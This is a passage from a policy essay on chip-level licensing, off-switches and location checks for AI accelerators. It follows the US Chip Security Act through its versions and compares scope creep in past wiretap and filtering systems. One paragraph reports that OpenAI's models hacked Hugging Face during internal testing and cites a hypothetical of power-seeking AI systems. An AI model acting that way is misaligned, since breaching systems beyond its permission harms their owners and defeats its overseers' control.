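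The owner can see a licence's expiry approaching but cannot block it, because the chip stops by default if no renewal arrives. If an issuer fails to sign renewals, every chip that needs its signature will stop. Using separate keys for 20 batches would help if 20 independent organisations held them, because one failed issuer would then stop only about 5% of the chips. If a single office held all 20 keys, an outage there could still stop every chip.

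Both designs could also be extended. Petrie expects that a firmware update could add finer controls to the 2024 version, and that later security blocks might run only approved models or workloads. CNAS sees an advantage in letting governments require the features now and leave them unused until they are needed. The same arrangement left Vodafone Greece with a wiretap function it had never asked for. The firmware version adds a modest amount of privileged code, while the embedded one puts thousands of new circuits in the path of the chip's ordinary calculations.

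No licence or off-switch both works against smugglers and avoids systemic risk. If the chip keeps running when it receives nothing from the issuer, a smuggler only has to disconnect it. If it stops, anyone who can cut off the issuer can stop lawful chips too. Long terms, reserves and independent issuers can make a mass shutdown slower and less likely. A lock whose key the owner holds avoids the risk, but it protects only against thieves and does not constrain the buyer.

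Supporters accept the risk for two main reasons, one of which is trade. CNAS argues that without some assurance about where chips end up, Washington will extend its restrictions to more countries, so a buyer in Vietnam may have to choose between a licensed chip and no chip. This argument could well persuade the buyer, but it justifies licences only for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. It doesn't justify putting an American hospital's chips under the same issuer.

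The other reason is the danger from AI itself. Petrie (2025) imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Regulators could then withhold licences widely while they worked out what to do. The system's purpose in that situation is to let them stop everyone's chips. Someone who thinks such an emergency is likely could reasonably accept occasional outages, even costly ones.

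The argument depends on how much an off-switch would add to simpler ways of stopping. A government can order data centres in its own territory to cut the power, and Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors or cameras could confirm that particular servers were unplugged. A US bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would similarly rely on orders, in this case to AI companies. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill followed an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, according to Sweezy (2026), in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. A legal order can also be mistaken or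 abused, but the people who receive it can question it, and data centres and models keep running if no order is issued.

A chip-level switch could work against owners who would ignore an order, including smugglers and uncooperative governments, but only on chips made with the feature. Petrie points out that new hardware takes years to design and longer to displace what people already own. So for some time the owners hardest to reach could keep using older chips, while lawful buyers of new ones took on the risk that the issuer stops sending licences.

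## How mandates grow and governments reuse what exists

A buyer who accepts a chip feature is also exposed to how later officials use it. Opponents of chip checks therefore warn of scope creep, the gradual extension of a mechanism to purposes, users or data that lawmakers did not approve. Older wiretap, filtering and tracking systems provide some evidence of how often this happens and who has to agree to it.

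### How a telephone law came to cover the internet

Congress wrote CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, with telephone calls in mind. The law exempted "information services", which most people at the time took to include internet access. In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply the law to broadband. The FCC agreed in 2005. It gave broadband providers and internet phone companies whose customers could call ordinary numbers until May 2007 to comply.

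The FCC did this without a new law. CALEA allowed it to add any service that had replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if doing so was in the public interest. The FCC reasoned that broadband had replaced the use of phone lines for dial-up internet access. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one in *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006).

The replacement clause was a sensible precaution, because without it a phone company could have escaped the law by changing its technology. But eleven years later, it also let an agency extend the law to a kind of network that hardly anyone had at home in 1994.

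CALEA did not keep growing at that rate. The FCC left out private networks, such as those universities run for their own members. In the early 2010s the FBI wanted to extend the law to messaging services, but Congress never passed the legislation this would have required.

### A new list for the same machine

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with a list of fingerprints of known images, and Apple's staff would review an account after about 30 matches. Engineers call this client-side scanning because it happens on the user's device before any encryption.

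*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) was a reply from fourteen computer scientists, eleven of whom had also co-written *Keys Under Doormats*. They argued that the software would search for whatever was on the list, so if somebody added the fingerprint of a protest poster, the phone would search for that too. Users could not check the list, since it contained only fingerprints and the original images were illegal to possess. Apple promised to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, and to refuse government requests for others. The scientists objected that this was a policy, which a government could order Apple to change.

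A British case shows the danger that a tool built for one purpose will be used for another. In 2004 the telecom company BT built a filter called Cleanfeed to block websites with child abuse images. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films, and the court ordered BT to use Cleanfeed. BT already had the technology, so the cost of complying was small.

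Apple suspended its scanning plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, it repeated part of its critics' argument, warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for others.

A location check also depends on a list, in this case of forbidden countries, and a government could add a country without changing any software on the chips. But a signed reply contains only the chip's identity and a random number, so changing the list could not make the reply reveal what the chip is computing. A guarantee processor, which can read all of a chip's traffic, is much more like Apple's scanner, because a new rule could make it look for something else in the same data.

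### Orders to use a power the company already has

Some cars have a built-in phone and microphone so that the driver can call for help. In one such system, the company could open the line remotely after a theft and listen to the people in the car. The FBI obtained court orders requiring the company to use this function to listen to suspects. In *Company v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled against the FBI, two to one.

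The judges ruled against the FBI on narrow grounds. American wiretap law requires wiretaps to interfere as little as possible with the customer's service, and the driver could not reach the emergency operator while the FBI was listening. The court accepted that the government could order such a company to help with a wiretap. If the system had been able to handle an emergency call and a wiretap at the same time, the FBI might well have won.

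In 2016 the FBI wanted to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A judge ordered Apple to write a version of its software without this protection and sign it so the phone would accept it. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work.

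Apple refused, saying that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks and that many more requests would follow. The Manhattan district attorney alone had about 175 locked iPhones waiting. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another judge denied the government a similar order, partly because Congress had considered imposing such a duty on companies like Apple and had not done so. The FBI then paid an outside company to open the San Bernardino phone and dropped its request, so no higher court decided the question.

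British law gives ministers a more direct power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they can send a company a notice requiring it to maintain the ability to hand over data, and the company may not reveal that it has received one. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a notice covering encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users and challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But according to the *Financial Times*, Britain sent a new notice in September covering only British users.

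Nvidia holds a similar power over its chips because it signs their firmware. An order to sign special firmware for a suspected smuggler's chips would resemble the San Bernardino order, and Nvidia could object that its engineers would have to create something new. If the chips already contained a dormant off-switch, Nvidia would lose that objection, so the switch would be a legal risk as well as a technical one. The dispute would then be closer to the car case, where the function already existed and the company won only because the wiretap blocked emergency calls.

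### China's questions to Nvidia

A mandate can also damage trust abroad before anyone builds the feature. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its export-compliant H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips. It published no evidence that the H20 had such a function, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

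The press reported in the following weeks that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Suspicion may not have been the main reason, since Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare encourages that. Still, American lawmakers had given the regulator material it could quote. When Congress moved to put its chip bills into the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing objected again, this time calling American chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

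China reacted to tracking in general. It is hard to say whether a published, limited design would have reassured the regulator, because nobody had one to offer in 2025.

### The Chip Security Act, version by version

The Chip Security Act has changed a great deal since Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The table compares that first text (Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*) with the version he offered as an amendment to the defence bill in late June 2026 (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

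| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification, within 180 days | A reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, within a year |
| Permitted methods | Any feasible technique for verifying location | Inspections, statements from a trusted company, pings, or other methods that Commerce accepts |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
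| Who must supply information for a register | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips |
| Further mechanisms after a study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Off-switches | No clause | A clause saying that the law does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Chips in the United States | No explicit exemption | Exempt |

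Most of the changes make the bill narrower. The list of permitted methods and the clause on off-switches both appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July of that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main passages. Under that version, Commerce could already choose whether to require further mechanisms, but its rule still had to include a duty to report failed checks. Three months later, including that duty had become optional too.

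The register, by contrast, expanded. Every version lets Commerce record the location and current user of each exported chip. In 2025 it could demand this information only from companies with an export licence or similar authorisation, but by June 2026 it could also ask a security contractor or a reseller. This would help investigators follow a chip through several sales, but it would also create the kind of central list that intruders looked for in phone companies.

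Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill and says she has no legal expertise, wants Commerce to be required to keep the register, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty on AI. That may be a good use for them, but it is not the purpose of an anti-smuggling law. She proposed this second use when Congress had not yet passed the bill.

### What the off-switch clause allows

Under the June 2026 clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). The same wording applies to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and to anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

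The clause makes clear that the law does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not explicitly forbid Commerce from requiring one. A chip company could argue in court that Congress would not have mentioned kill switches unless it wanted to prohibit them, and a judge might agree. The department's lawyers could answer that Congress would have written an explicit ban if it had wanted one.

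A firm ban would say that the Secretary "may not require" such a mechanism. It would also have to cover the department's other powers, which the June text expressly leaves intact. Commerce can already attach conditions to individual export licences, so if the ban applied only to this section, the department could still require the mechanism through those conditions.

### Is the study a path to expansion?

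The bill requires Commerce to study further mechanisms after the first rules take effect. In the May 2025 text, the study had to cover workload verification and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. Commerce could also recommend mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy aim the Secretary considered appropriate. It then had to impose whatever it found suitable, so the text would have made the system easy to expand.

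The June 2026 text removes both methods and the broad aim, but it still directs Commerce to examine "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use of the chips, which easily covers workload verification. Any new mechanism would have to improve on the existing ones, and the Secretary would have to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. The study must also estimate costs, effects on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities. These duties are useful, but the Secretary can still decide to go ahead after fulfilling them.

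The officials who promise today that they want only location checks would make few of the decisions about new mechanisms. If the June text became law in December 2026, the first study would be due by December 2028, a few weeks before a new president takes office. Three annual studies would follow, the last in December 2031. Commerce has up to two years after completing a study to impose new mechanisms. If each annual study restarts that period, the power would last until December 2033.

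Several of the bill's definitions can also grow. It covers certain listed chips and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Like CALEA's clause on replacement services, this wording is a reasonable way to stop companies from avoiding the law, in this case by changing a model number. The forbidden destinations are countries under an American arms embargo and "any other country determined by the Secretary". However, Commerce must keep adjusting the definition of covered chips so that it includes only those meant for data centres.

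So the study still offers a path to expanding the mandate, but a narrower one than in 2025. The most likely next step seems to be a requirement to report who uses the chips, because it would need no new hardware and fit the bill's purpose of catching smugglers.

### The defence bill in December 2026

Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October 2026. In November the chip provisions still offered a choice of inspections, company statements or pings, according to MIT Technology Review reporting cited in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

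On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says his was the last approval that House and Senate leaders needed. As of 4 December, negotiators expected to release the text within days, and neither chamber had voted on it. The final wording could still differ from the June amendment on any of the points above.

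The measures seem to have a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects President Trump to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told the programme there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

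### How export powers grew in 2026

While Congress debated the bill, the executive branch found new uses for powers it already had. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most advanced AI models, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

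Commerce could do this by giving an order to a company within its jurisdiction, without a switch inside a chip or a model. The episode somewhat weakens the case for off-switches where American companies are concerned. It also strengthens the worry about reuse, since Commerce used rules that most people associated with shipments abroad to take two products off the market for 19 days.

The November rule on remote access was a more predictable extension. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, which the older rules on shipping chips did not prevent. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Commerce announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three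 days later.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance. If this is the measure Commerce normally uses for chips, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

Under the rule, Commerce needs to know who is renting chips and how much computing power they receive. Location checks do not reveal who the renters are. One stated purpose of the Chip Security Act's study is to improve compliance with the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the export rules. Each time Commerce widens those rules, more kinds of checks could count as improving compliance, without any amendment to the Chip Security Act.

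Nvidia's own monitoring has expanded even faster. Its Fleet Intelligence software went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds in less than a year, and according to Faisal, it can now track chips for US government audits. The Information reported in November that Nvidia also asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips. No statute required these measures. Nvidia faced pressure from Congress and could refuse to sell scarce chips to a company that objected, so a ban that binds only the government would not have stopped the expansion.

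### Do slippery-slope arguments prove too much?

Supporters of chip checks can fairly object that a government could expand almost any system beyond its original purpose. It could use number plates to follow its critics and tax records to punish them, but few people would abolish either. If the possibility of abuse were enough to reject a system, it would also rule out the signed firmware updates that keep chips secure. Opponents of the checks also tend to choose their examples from systems that were expanded, and nobody has counted those that were not.

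Legal scholar Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) offers a more useful version of the argument by examining how a first step can make a second more likely. One way is by lowering the second step's cost. A city that has already paid for street cameras can add recording or face recognition for much less than the cost of building the whole system, so a proposal that was once too expensive may now pass.

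This test separates the plausible fears about chips from the weaker ones. A government that introduces a location check has to pay for a register, a staff and regular contact with data centres. Adding countries or asking for customers' names would then cost little. But the check would do little to reduce the cost of putting thousands of security blocks in the silicon or adding a meter that counts operations, because engineers would still have to design and build those.

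Other systems have clearly stayed within their limits or shrunk. Germany has charged lorries for using its motorways since 2005, and on-board units record where many of them drive. The toll law forbids any other use of the data, including by the police. Between 2008 and 2013, a man fired hundreds of shots at vehicles on German motorways. The federal police could not search the toll records for a suspect, so they set up their own number-plate readers, which helped them catch him. The ban held throughout the case, even though breaking it would have been popular. The head of the federal police asked for access to toll data afterwards.

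Singapore's only safeguard against other uses of its Covid contact-tracing data was a government promise to the public. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal law, and had already used it in a murder investigation. After public anger, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

In the United States, Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed investigators to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006, a secret court accepted that this could include nearly every American's call records. Edward Snowden revealed this bulk collection in 2013. The section was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Congress let the power itself lapse in 2020.

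These are a handful of well-known cases, so they don't show how often mandates grow. Officials or judges expanded CALEA, BT's filter, the use of Singapore's tracing data and Section 215 under existing law. The FBI's plan for messaging services and the German police chief's request both needed a new law, and neither got one. A chip mandate is therefore safest if the legislature has to approve any extension.

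### Which limits bind a later government

Legislators can limit a chip check in several ways, but few of the limits survive a change of government:

| Limit | Does it bind the present government? | Does it bind a later one? |
|---|---|---|
| An official promise | Only politically | No |
| A statutory ban | Yes, if it covers every power the agency could use | Until the legislature repeals it |
| An expiry date | Yes | It forces a later legislature to vote, but that legislature can renew the power |
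| A public specification | It makes changes visible | Yes, unless a secret order can override it |
| Hardware that cannot do more | Yes | Yes, for chips already sold |

A statutory ban stops officials from extending a system without the legislature's approval. A later Congress can repeal the ban, but repeal takes time and happens in public. That delay and publicity were enough to protect the German toll data.

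An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to continue a mandate. The June 2026 text sets one for the annual studies but not for the chip mandate. Congress could let the whole mandate lapse after, say, five years unless it voted to renew it. Renewal can become routine, though, and an expiry date alone cannot remove software from chips or erase a register. The law would have to order both, or what remained could be a security weakness long after the mandate ended, as the weak encryption left over from the 1990s was.

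**A public specification** lets owners compare the software on their machines with the published version and refuse a version that does more, though it does not forbid anything by itself. A secret order like the British notices could defeat this check by requiring the maker to ship altered software without telling anyone. Owners who build the location program from published code could still detect a change to that program, but not a change to chip firmware that only Nvidia can read and sign.

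**Limited hardware** is the only one of these that a later government cannot undo by changing the law. If a chip has no circuit for metering its work and its firmware cannot do the metering instead, a new rule can apply only to future chips. Ansari cites estimates that developing chips with such a circuit and getting them into common use would take five and a half to eight years, longer than a presidential term.

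But an H100 is not limited in this way. Its firmware can already affect how it runs, and Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme was designed as an update for existing chips. A software location check could therefore leave the owner as well protected as before, yet give no lasting guarantee. The maker could strengthen the guarantee by building chips that refuse certain kinds of update, but it could not then use those updates to fix a security flaw.
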